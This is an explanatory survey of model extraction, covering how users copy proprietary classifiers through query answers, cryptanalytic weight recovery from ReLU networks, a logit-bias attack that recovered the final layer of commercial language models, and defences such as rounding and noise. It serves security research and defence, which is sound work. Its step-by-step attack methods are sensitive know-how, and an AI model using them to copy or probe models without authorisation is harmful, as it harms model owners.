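# Protecting proprietary machine learning models from the users who run them

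## What a user can steal and what a defence can promise

Model extraction is the copying of a machine learning model by someone who is allowed to use it but not to own it. They either build an imitation from the model's answers or recover its parameters. The original is called the victim model and the copy the surrogate model. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues showed that extraction worked against classifiers on the paid prediction services of BigML and Amazon, and a decade of attacks and defences has followed.

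Most of this work concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a road sign "stop" or "speed limit 80". In a neural network, the input passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple function to them, most often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers fit a set of labelled examples. After training, the weights and the arrangement of the layers determine everything the model computes. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into confidence scores that add up to one, and the class with the highest score is the label.

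Services differ in how much of a model's output they return, and attacks are generally easier when they return more. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five levels: the label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, all the scores, and the raw logits.

A model is worth stealing because copying it costs far less than making it. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) names three expenses: collecting the training data, training many trial versions to find good settings, and the final training run. *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses* (Asokan, 2025) adds labelling the data and the expertise to choose a training method. Secrecy also matters for security. Someone who holds the weights of a spam filter can compute messages that slip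 past it, and the weights of a face recogniser can be enough to reconstruct pictures of the people in its training data. *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) uses "theft" for the motive of avoiding the expense of making a model and "reconnaissance" for the motive of preparing such attacks.

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) calculated how much a thief would save in the case of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images that would cost about $2,400 to label at Amazon's prices. An attacker who has no images and sends 20 million synthetic queries saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who already holds 3,000 suitable images breaks even at 80 cents a query. They conclude that the practical threat is often exaggerated, because most of an attack's success comes from the attacker's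 own data.

That seems right for small image classifiers, whose training pictures anyone can scrape from the internet. It is less clear when the victim's data is private, but even then the gain can be modest. Jagielski and colleagues queried a classifier trained on a billion Instagram images and used its answers to label a tenth of ImageNet, a public image collection. Their best surrogate reached 64.5% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for the same method using ImageNet's own labels.

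### Three positions a user can hold

What a user can steal depends first on their access to the model. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which states what the attacker can see and do, what they already know, and what they want.

A customer of a remote service has black-box access. The model runs on the owner's machines, and the customer sees only the inputs they send and the answers they get back. The owner can charge for queries, count them, make the answers less precise or close the account.

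The owner of a phone or car that runs the model locally has white-box access, meaning they can inspect the code, memory and stored weights. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) lists privacy, speed and bandwidth as reasons to ship models this way, and notes that regulation in fields such as healthcare and finance often restricts sending sensitive data to a server. The usual protection is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor whose memory the device's owner and operating system are not meant to be able to read. It is intended to give the owner no more access to the model than a remote customer has.

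In the remaining arrangement, the company runs a small, sensitive part of the model on a machine it trusts, and the user's device does most of the arithmetic. Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) say in *SLIP-SEC* that cost pushes owners to move work onto hardware they do not control. The user sees some of the weights and every message that passes between the two machines, so the secrecy of the other weights depends on what those messages reveal.

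Each of these users can also query the model and record its answers. The owner of a device and the partner in a split computation can therefore learn anything a remote customer can learn this way.

### Four kinds of copy

Attackers also have different goals, and a defence against one may do nothing to prevent another. For a remote customer, these goals range from easy to impossible.

The easiest goal for an attacker is a surrogate model with similar accuracy to the victim's, meaning that it answers a similar share of test inputs correctly. The standard method is to send unlabelled examples to the victim and train the surrogate on the labels it returns, a form of distillation (training one model on another's outputs). On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Jagielski and colleagues reached 95.82% accuracy with only 250 queries against a victim that scored 97.36%. They generously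 assumed that the attacker already had the victim's training images, though not the labels.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. If the victim gets 90 of 100 test images right, a perfect copy has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A surrogate that corrects five of the ten mistakes and otherwise agrees with the victim has 95% accuracy and 95% fidelity. A thief would prefer this surrogate because it is more accurate, but someone planning to fool the victim would prefer the perfect copy, because an input that fools the surrogate is more likely to fool the victim too if the two make mistakes on the same inputs.

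Randomness in training limits the fidelity of a retrained copy. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker everything about the victim's training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, except the random choices. The resulting models agreed with the victim on 93.4% of test images. Fixing the random starting weights and the order of the data raised this only to 93.7%, and the remaining disagreement came from irregularities in the graphics processor. The limit varies by dataset, and fidelity passed 97% on SVHN, but some gap is hard to avoid.

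It is harder still to build a surrogate that agrees with the victim on every possible input, including images that look like static. Attackers who manage this work out the weights from the victim's outputs instead of retraining. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and the change of slope across a crease reveals the weights of one neuron. Carlini and colleagues used this to recover a network of 100,000 weights in under an hour, with about three million queries and a worst-case output error of 2⁻²⁵. They needed to know the architecture and to see outputs at full 64-bit precision.

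Later attacks need only the label, but they are not always efficient. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single neuron that almost never switches off can block the attack, and that finding an input that makes it switch becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports that label-only recovery now extends to some convolutional networks, the usual type for images, but that those using a common step called max pooling remain an open problem.

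A user who can only query a model cannot recover its exact weights, because different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, doubling the bias (a constant added to the neuron's weighted inputs) and all the weights going into a ReLU neuron, then halving the weights coming out, doesn't change what the network computes. Neither does reordering the neurons in a layer along with their connections. Queries can at best narrow the model down to a family of networks that behave identically, but any of these is enough for a thief who only wants to run the model.

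This order of difficulty doesn't apply to someone who has white-box access without a TEE protecting the model. Copying the file gives them the exact weights, and with those the function, fidelity and accuracy.

### Guarantees and measurements

A claim that a defence works can rest on a formal guarantee or an empirical result. A formal guarantee is a proof that, under a stated assumption, no attacker in a stated class can learn more than a certain amount. An empirical result is the score that specific attacks reached with a stated budget. The score measures empirical leakage, which is how much those attacks recovered.

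The split protocol of Jain and colleagues puts part of the model on the user's device. They assume that this part is useless on its own and that users follow the protocol faithfully but study everything they see. By comparing the real exchange with an idealised one, they prove that such users learn nothing from taking part beyond the input, the output and the weights on their device.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, examined schemes that put only part of a model inside a TEE to save time, since shielding the whole model can slow it down by a factor of 50. Their attacker used an established retraining attack, public pre-trained models and a number of queries below 1% of the size of the training data. Against five such schemes, the attacker's surrogate copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as those made against a fully shielded model. With no protection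 at all, they were 4.24 times as accurate. These results are strong evidence that the schemes leak, because one successful attack is enough to show it, whereas a failed attack would show much less about whether a scheme is secure.

Suppose a company sells a classifier that identifies garden plants with 90% accuracy. To hinder copying, it scrambles the confidence scores but leaves the labels unchanged. Its engineers test the defence with the best attack they know, which trains a surrogate model to reproduce the scores. After 10,000 queries the surrogate is 60% accurate, and they publish that figure. Then a user who has read about the defence ignores the scores, trains a surrogate on the labels alone, and reaches 84% with the same number of queries. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed around a known defence. The published figure was correct for the attack the engineers tested,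 but it did not limit what other attacks could achieve.

Suppose instead that the company sells the classifier in a sealed box and proves that nobody who sees only the messages going in and out can learn more than the labels. A user opens the box, clips a probe to the power supply and works out the weights from fluctuations in the current. The proof is still valid because it covers only what a user can learn from the messages.

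Monitoring power use is a realistic way to steal a model. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some small networks are extremely hard to copy exactly through queries. For a certain class with two layers of width 3*k*, an attacker needs on the order of *p*ᵏ queries, where *p* is the number of values an input feature can take. With 8-bit pixels (*p* = 256) and *k* = 10, that is roughly 10²⁴ queries. But the theorem applies only to an attacker who sees just inputs and outputs, and they point out that Batina and colleagues had already recovered neural network weights by monitoring the power use of the microprocessor running the network.

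The theorem also shows only that exact copying is hard, and this does not carry over to an attacker's other goals. The networks it covers are hard to copy exactly because they return zero on all but a tiny part of the input space. A surrogate that always returns zero would miss that part but still agree with the victim on nearly every input.

A proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they satisfy its assumptions. An experiment on a real device can expose a leak that those assumptions left out, but only if somebody thinks to look for it. The experimental evidence is weaker than it should be because researchers often don't state the conditions they assume. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a small fraction set out their threat model explicitly.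 When they grouped the papers by what the attacker knew, the largest comparable group had at most 11 papers. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, argue that defences should be compared only when they reduce the model's usefulness to honest users by the same amount, since any defence can protect a model by giving bad answers.

### The black-box floor

No scheme that returns the correct answer to every query can hide what a user can learn from those answers alone. This unavoidable leakage is the black-box floor. A user who sends *n* inputs ends up with *n* inputs and their correct answers, whatever encryption or shielding protects the model. Any method that builds a surrogate from such pairs therefore works just as well on the protected model as on an unprotected one.

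Designers of defences mostly accept that a model's outputs leak some information about it, and build this into their definitions of security. Zhang and colleagues treat a fully shielded model that returns only labels as the best protection available, and do not try to prevent leakage through the labels. Jain and colleagues call a split safe if the user's share of the weights gives an attacker essentially no advantage over black-box queries. Carlini and colleagues observe that work on secure inference, which lets two parties run a model without showing each other their data or weights, tends to assume that the predictions themselves reveal little. Their own attack casts doubt on that assumption.

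How much of a model a user can recover from its answers alone varies widely. Wang and colleagues' simplest case is a linear function. With *d* inputs it has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries with exact numerical answers determine it completely, and even a flawless proof that the user learns only the answers would not protect it. They also rebuilt text classifiers to similar accuracy with queries amounting to 5% of the victim's training set. By contrast, some contrived networks take 10²⁴ queries to copy exactly. Returning labels instead of scores reduces how much a user can recover, as does capping the number of queries.

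The attacker's own data matters at least as much. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of resembling the images a CIFAR-10 classifier was built for, so a user with no relevant data wastes nearly every query. They say that no defence can stop a user who already has the right images, and so wastes no queries, without also worsening the model's answers on the inputs customers care about.

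Nobody can yet calculate how much a user can learn about a realistic model from black-box queries alone. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that current theory is insufficient to quantify the limits of extraction, which leaves experiment as the only guide. A guarantee that a user learns "no more than from black-box queries" therefore depends on a measured amount, which can rise whenever someone finds a better way to learn from the same answers. An owner who finds that amount too high has to alter some answers or refuse some users, which makes the service worse for honest customers too.

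## Copying classifiers by querying them: BigML, Amazon and later attacks

By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all let customers upload data, train a model on the company's computers and query it over the internet. On Google and BigML, a model's owner could also charge other customers for each prediction. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues worked out how many predictions a customer would have to buy to build a copy they could run for free. For simple models, a few hundred or a few thousand were often enough.

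The researchers assume an attacker who has black-box access and knows nothing about the training data except any summary statistics the service publishes. The attacker usually knows the type of model, because most services document it. The services returned very precise confidence scores (Amazon gave 16 significant digits and BigML five decimal places) and accepted queries with some features missing. Both conveniences were meant for honest customers, but they also helped the attacker a great deal. The researchers trained the victim models for the live attacks in their own accounts, and they told the companies about the results in February 2016.

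### Solving for a logistic model

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers, and every service they examined offered it. A model with *d* numerical features has one weight for each feature and a bias, β. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and the bias, and converts the sum into a probability *p*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + β))

The odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), are then e raised to the power of that sum. Taking the natural logarithm removes the exponential:

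ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + β

The attacker chose the features and the service returned *p*, so the only unknowns are the *d* weights and the bias, and the equation is linear in all of them. Each query gives one equation, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for the unknowns if the inputs are not redundant. With two features, for example, the three points must not lie on one line. Random inputs are almost never redundant. With fewer than *d* + 1 queries, infinitely many models fit the answers.

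Suppose a lender's model has two features, income and debt, each on a scale where 0 and 1 are ordinary values. A customer sends three queries:

| Income | Debt | Probability returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8808 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1824 | −1.5 |

The first row gives the bias, −1. In the second row, the weight on income plus the bias is 2, so the weight is 3. In the third, the weight on debt plus the bias is −1.5, so the weight is −0.5. The customer now has all the model's parameters and can compute its predictions without paying the lender. For an applicant with income 2 and debt 4, the sum is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95.3%.

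Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic models trained on a range of public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the original on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. At Google's prices, the attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so training on more data doesn't make a model harder to copy.

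With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, but a standard optimiser can still find the one model that fits. A five-class model with 530 unknowns took 530 queries to copy perfectly, and half as many gave 99.96% agreement on test data. Neural networks are harder to copy because the optimiser can stop at a model that fits fairly well but is not the right one. For a network with 2,225 unknowns and one hidden layer of 20 neurons, agreement on test data was 98.17% after 1,112 queries and 99.96% after 11,125.

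A copy also makes it easier to attack the training data. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model by querying it about 20,600 times per person. Tramèr and colleagues instead copied the model with 41,216 queries and ran the reconstruction on their copy. They recovered the faces of all 40 people in the training set with about a twentieth of the queries the direct method would have needed.

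Amazon's service posed an extra problem because it transformed each input before passing it to the logistic model. By default, it sorted every numerical feature into bins, such as age ranges, and gave each bin its own weight. The attackers found the edges of the bins by varying one feature at a time and noting where the answer jumped. Amazon treated a missing feature as zero, so the attackers could then send queries with only one feature filled in and solve for its weights separately.

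### Tracing a decision tree

BigML let model owners charge only for decision trees. A tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether a loan exceeds $5,000, until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, that holds a label and a confidence score. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same score, so there is no smooth formula to solve. But if every leaf has a different score, a user can tell from the score which leaf an input reached.

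Tramèr and colleagues built their path-finding attack on this. Their example is a small tree that tests an item's size, from 0 to 100, and its colour. The attacker queries red items of sizes 50, 0 and 100 and gets three different scores. The tree must therefore have thresholds between those sizes, and the attacker finds them at 40 and 60 by repeatedly halving the gaps. The first leaf covers red items larger than 40 and up to 60. The attacker then varies the colour in the same way. Each new score indicates a new leaf, where the attacker repeats the search until no unexplored leaves remain.

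Leaving features out of queries let an attacker copy a BigML decision tree with far fewer of them. When the tree reached a test on a missing feature, it stopped and returned the score at that point, so an empty query returned the score at the top of the tree. The attacker then filled in one feature at a time, and only the feature used in the first test changed the answer. Working down the tree in this way cut the queries for a 318-leaf tree from 101,057 to 29,609.

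The top-down version also helped when leaves shared scores. A tree trained on a survey about steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score. The basic attack missed some branches, and its copy agreed with the original on 92.45% of test inputs, while the top-down copy agreed on all of them. Across eight public trees, the top-down copies agreed with the originals on at least 99.7% of test inputs.

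The main results for the two services were as follows. All four copies agreed with their victims on every input tested.

| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
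| BigML | Decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Most of that time went on waiting for answers. The two Amazon models cost 7 and 15 cents to copy.

### When the service returns only labels

If the service stops returning scores, an obvious countermeasure, the customer in the lending example sees only "approve" or "reject" but can still find where the decision changes. With debt at 0, the label flips at an income of one third, and with debt at 1 it flips at one half. The line through these two points separates approvals from rejections and gives the ratio of the two weights and the bias, 3 : −0.5 : −1. The customer can then reproduce every decision, but not the probabilities, because multiplying all three numbers by ten would leave the labels unchanged. Locating each flip to within a millionth takes about 20 queries, so the attack needs about 40 instead of three.

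Lowd and Meek published an attack of this kind before the prediction services existed in their 2016 form. When Tramèr and colleagues ran it on the two-class logistic models, it needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. Another method trains a rough surrogate, queries the target model on the inputs where the surrogate's predictions are least certain, retrains, and repeats. It needed only 827 queries to produce a copy that agreed with the target on more than 99% of inputs.

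Copying models with several classes took 26,000 queries on average to reach over 99.9% agreement, about 100 times as many as with scores. For small neural networks, 108,200 queries gave 99.16% agreement on test data and would cost about $11 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction. Hiding the scores (or rounding them, a milder defence) therefore made these attacks slower without making them expensive. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying a neural network from labels would save money compared with paying for predictions honestly, but whether it does depends on how many predictions the thief wants.

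### Training a surrogate on the victim's answers

Solving equations works when the attacker knows the model's form and the model has few unknowns. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried the 2016 approach on image classifiers, which have millions of weights, and it did no better than guessing. They instead trained a surrogate on pictures unrelated to the victim's task.

Their attacker doesn't know the victim's training data, its architecture or even what its classes mean. The attacker sends the victim many miscellaneous photographs, records the full list of scores for each, and trains a surrogate to give the same scores. The table shows the results after 60,000 queries with random ImageNet pictures. The last column gives the share of the victim's classes that also appear in ImageNet.

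| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 75.4% | 42% |
| 200 species of bird | 76.5% | 68.0% | 1% |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 74.9% | 66.5% | 15% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 47.7% | 0% |

The bird result is the most surprising, because the surrogate's training images included almost none of the species it had to tell apart. A list of 200 scores gives much more information than a label, because even when the picture shows something else, the scores indicate which species it most resembles and how closely.

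The eye disease result is weaker than the raw accuracies suggest. Random guessing among five equally common grades is right 20% of the time. The victim model beat that by 38.1 points and the surrogate by 27.7, about 73% as much.

The attacker in these experiments also had more advantages than the description suggests. The victim and the surrogate had the same architecture, and both started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Orekondy and colleagues found that the attack also works across different architectures, but a thief would still need a good public model to start from. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) lists this requirement among the attack's assumptions, along with a service that returns every score.

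Orekondy and colleagues also tried choosing the pictures more carefully, using a program that learned which categories were most useful. It favoured those for which the victim gave confident predictions and the surrogate gave different ones. When the pool of pictures included the victim's own training set, this program reached the same accuracy on birds with 10,000 queries as random selection did with 60,000. With ImageNet alone, it raised the final accuracy on birds only from 68.0% to 69.7%, and it lowered the accuracy on eye disease. They also made what they call a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for $30.

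An attacker without suitable pictures can train another neural network to generate images that make informative queries. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), such attacks take millions of queries, while Orekondy and colleagues needed thousands. Shafran and colleagues calculated that with millions of queries, even a tiny price per query can make the theft unprofitable.

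At the other extreme, an attacker may have the right pictures and lack only the labels, as in the SVHN attack by Jagielski and colleagues. Their method, MixMatch, predicts labels for the pictures the attacker hasn't queried and trains on those predictions alongside the victim's answers. On CIFAR-10, where the victim was 95.75% accurate, ordinary training on 250 answers produced a surrogate with 53.35% accuracy. MixMatch reached 87.98% with the same 250 answers, higher than the 86.51% from ordinary training on 4,000. With 4,000 answers, MixMatch reached 93.29% accuracy and 93.99% fidelity.

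These budgets are small, but they leave out the cost of finding 50,000 relevant images. Few outsiders could collect that many retinal scans, for example. Those who could would otherwise need an expert to label the scans, so the victim model's answers would be worth a lot to them.

The classifier's answers also help less as the attacker gets more labelled data from elsewhere. Jagielski and colleagues also attacked the Instagram-trained classifier with all 1.3 million ImageNet pictures instead of a tenth of them. A surrogate trained on ImageNet's own labels had the correct label among its top five guesses for 93.70% of images. Training on the classifier's answers instead raised this only to 94.26%.

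Researchers still use these attacks to test new ideas. For example, *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses the 2019 attack and the standard method of training a copy on a service's scores. It takes the attacker's queries from the same dataset as the victim's training data, an assumption more favorable to the attacker than the one Orekondy and colleagues made.

Even a surrogate that closely matches the victim on ordinary images agrees with it less often on other kinds. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the two models agreed on 93.4% of test images, 67.1% of images altered to fool the victim, and 60.2% of images of pure noise. Someone who wants a copy that behaves identically on every input has to recover the victim's weights.

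### Recovering the weights of a ReLU network

Jagielski and colleagues did this first for networks with one hidden layer, using only queries. They recovered a digit classifier with 12,500 weights from about 150,000 queries, and the copy agreed with it on all 10,000 test images. For a network with 100,000 weights, they used 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed with the original on two images. They then combined direct recovery with some training to correct errors, and reached 99.31% fidelity on a network of 400,000 weights with about 4.8 million queries.

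Carlini and colleagues extended the attack to deeper networks. Both attacks exploit the points where a neuron switches on, because the slope of the network's output changes there. For example, a network with two inputs might have one hidden neuron that computes ReLU(2*x*₁ − 4*x*₂ + 1), which the network then multiplies by an outgoing weight of 3. The attacker knows none of these numbers and recovers them as follows.

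1. *Find a point where the neuron switches.* The attacker changes the input gradually along a straight line and watches how steeply the output rises or falls. The slope stays constant until some neuron switches on or off. At the point (0.5, 0.5), this neuron's sum is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so the slope changes there. The attacker can locate the point precisely by measuring the straight segments on either side and calculating where they meet.

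2. *Compare the slopes on the two sides.* Where the neuron is off, it contributes nothing to the output. Where it is on, it adds 3 × 2 = 6 to the slope in the *x*₁ direction and 3 × −4 = −12 to the slope in the *x*₂ direction. Every other neuron contributes the same amount on both sides, so subtracting one side from the other removes them all. The attacker is left with 6 and −12, or with −6 and 12 if they subtracted the other way round.

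3. *Take the ratio.* Dividing −12 by 6 gives −2, so the second weight is −2 times the first. The attacker can call the weights 1 and −2. The neuron's sum is zero at (0.5, 0.5), which makes the bias 0.5. These numbers are half the true ones, but an outgoing weight of 6 in place of 3 makes up the difference exactly.

4. *Work out the sign.* The weights −1 and 2 with a bias of −0.5 would produce the same bend in the same place. The only difference is which side of it the neuron is on. The slopes alone can't settle this, because ReLU(*z*) equals *z* + ReLU(−*z*), and the rest of the network could be supplying the extra *z*. The attacker therefore looks for a change to the input that affects only this neuron's sum, and tries pushing the sum above zero and then below. The output moves only when the neuron is on.

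Once the attacker knows all the neurons in the first layer, they can calculate that layer's outputs and treat the second layer as the new first layer. The final layer has no ReLU after it, so the attacker can recover it by solving linear equations.

Deeper layers are harder to copy. A bend in the output doesn't show which layer caused it, so the attacker runs the calculation on many bends as if they all came from the current layer. The bends that do come from it give the same weights repeatedly, while the others give results that look random. The attacker also can't set a hidden layer's inputs directly. At any given point, about half the neurons in the previous layer are off, and the attacker can't measure the weights on connections from those neurons. Carlini and colleagues therefore recovered part of a neuron's weights at one bend and part at another, and joined them where they overlapped.

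Small measurement errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, enough to make the third unrecoverable. The researchers added a step that refines each layer before the next is extracted, but it requires outputs with 64-bit precision. They say that adding noise or returning only the label would easily break their attack.

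Finding each neuron's sign was the most serious obstacle. The test in step 4 requires an input that changes one neuron's sum without changing the others, and such an input may not exist when a layer has more neurons than the network has inputs. Carlini and colleagues then had to try every combination of signs in the layer. For 20 neurons that is about a million combinations, but for 256 neurons it is 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 10⁷⁷. Their network of 100,000 weights had one hidden layer, and the deepest network they recovered had three hidden layers but only 1,110 weights.

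### Larger networks and label-only recovery

That search remained a barrier for four years. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues replaced it with a method whose running time grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons, instead of doubling with each added neuron. They demonstrated it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. The 2²⁵⁶ combinations had protected models only against the earlier algorithm, since nobody had proved that the signs were hard to find.

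Their method finds only signs, however, and assumes the attacker has already recovered everything else about the weights. In practice, the 2020 technique for recovering the rest rarely got beyond the third layer. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues improved it in *Navigating the Deep* (2025) and recovered at least eight layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

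Other researchers developed attacks that need only labels, not numerical outputs. Someone who sees only labels can't measure slopes, but they can trace the boundary where the label changes. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at an angle wherever a neuron switches on or off, and the angles carry information about the weights. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) used this in the first label-only attack that could, in theory, produce a copy identical in behaviour. The attack took several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) notes that its running time is exponential, although its number of queries is not.

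*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) also reduced the running time, and reported recovering nearly a million parameters from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. Neurons that almost never switch off can block this attack, and *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* proposed getting around them by looking for the missing information in the next layer.

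*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) combines that idea with a faster way to find signs, and carries out the whole attack using only labels. The victim models have four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and were trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The attack recovers every neuron except those that never or almost never switch on. The copies matched the victim models on more than 98% of 100,000 random noise inputs, which are a demanding test for a surrogate. But a practical image classifier would have hundreds or thousands of neurons per layer. *Normal Alignment* (2026), which improves the statistical vote that decides each neuron's sign, also works at a small scale, with images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels.

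Deep layers remain hard to extract even for attackers with unrealistic advantages. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their program access to the victim's gradients, the outputs of its hidden neurons and its parameters. On their largest artificial network, it still recovered no neurons from the deepest hidden layer. When they replaced the ReLU with a "leaky" version, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, it recovered between 51 and 57. This is likely because a leaky neuron never completely blocks the signal from earlier layers.

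Knowing the architecture may matter less in future. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes this requirement, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the same problem for convolutional networks.

Limited numerical precision is harder for attackers to overcome. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) points out that the polynomial-time attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and work only on fairly small or simple networks. It concludes that they don't apply to its own test models, which are convolutional networks that use 16-bit numbers and have layers that widen. Rounding to 16 bits can hide the small differences between outputs that an attacker uses to calculate a slope.

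Judging by the attacks published so far, surrogate training is a much greater threat to the owner of a large image classifier than exact recovery. But no one has proved that a large 16-bit network is safe, and defences designed against particular attacks have a poor record. One such defence, TraintoDefend, trains a network so that its neurons have similar weights, which makes it hard for an attacker to tell which partial results belong to the same neuron. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) defeats it by changing how the attacker groups those results.

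### The final layer of a language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes a form of exact recovery that has worked on very large commercial language models through their public interfaces, although it extracts only the last layer.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its earlier layers condense the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, and the last layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights to produce a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, while *h* may be only one or two thousand, so the logits can't vary freely. With three tokens and *h* = 2, for example, every possible set of three logits would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space.

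An attacker can use this to measure *h* by sending many different prompts, collecting the full set of logits for each, and counting how many of these sets are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The count rises with each new prompt until it reaches *h*. From the same data, the attacker can find the space in which all the logits lie, which determines the last layer's weights up to an unknown change of coordinates. The attacker can't tell from the outputs which coordinates the model uses, because the earlier layers could compensate for any such change.

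No service returned the full set of logits, but some made it possible to reconstruct them. These services returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers add a "logit bias" to make chosen tokens more or less likely. An attacker could add a large bias to a few unlikely tokens at a time to push them into the returned list, then subtract the bias and compare each one with a reference token. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave all the logits relative to that token's.

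For less than $20, the researchers extracted the last layers of two older OpenAI models and found that *h* was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also determined *h* for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. The attack requires no knowledge of the rest of the network, but it also reveals almost nothing about those other layers, and a language model can't run on its last layer alone. Thieves who want a working copy instead train their own model on text generated by the original.

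After learning of the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make it harder to carry out. The simplest remedy the paper proposes is to remove the logit bias, but honest customers use it to control what a model writes. A less restrictive option is to let customers block tokens but not boost them. The owner can also alter the model itself. Adding another non-linear step before the output would break the attacker's calculation, but would require considerable extra computation. Another suggestion is to widen the last layer with extra weights, small enough to leave the model's predictions essentially unchanged, so that an attacker who measures *h* gets the wrong number.

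## Altering the answers: from rounding to ModelGuard

A company can make its classifier harder to copy by changing the answers it sends back. The mildest changes only remove detail, by rounding the confidence scores, returning only the highest few, or returning only the label.

Returning only labels does little against an attacker who trains a surrogate on the answers. In *Prediction Poisoning* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz found that this lowered the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets surrogate by 0.2% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The loss grew with the number of classes and reached 23.4% on a dataset of 200 bird species.

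### Why averaging defeats random noise

The owner could add random noise to the scores instead. Suppose every answer is the true score plus fresh noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. An attacker sends the same input *k* times and averages the answers. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of *k* answers has a variance of *k*σ². Dividing the sum by *k* divides its variance by *k*², so the average has a variance of σ²/*k* and a standard deviation of σ/√*k*.

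If the true score is 0.70 and σ is 0.10, for example, the attacker's error shrinks as follows:

| Times the attacker sends the input | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 |

At Amazon's 2016 price, repeating a query 100 times would cost one cent. An honest customer who asks once gets the full error of 0.10, so this noise hurts customers more than thieves.

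The service can stop an attacker from averaging out the noise over repeated queries by always adding the same noise to the same input. But the attacker can instead send slightly cropped or rotated versions of a picture and average those answers. If the noise is independent from one version to the next, most of it still cancels. Training a surrogate also averages out noise, even without near-duplicates, because the surrogate is fitted to thousands of answers whose errors point in different directions.

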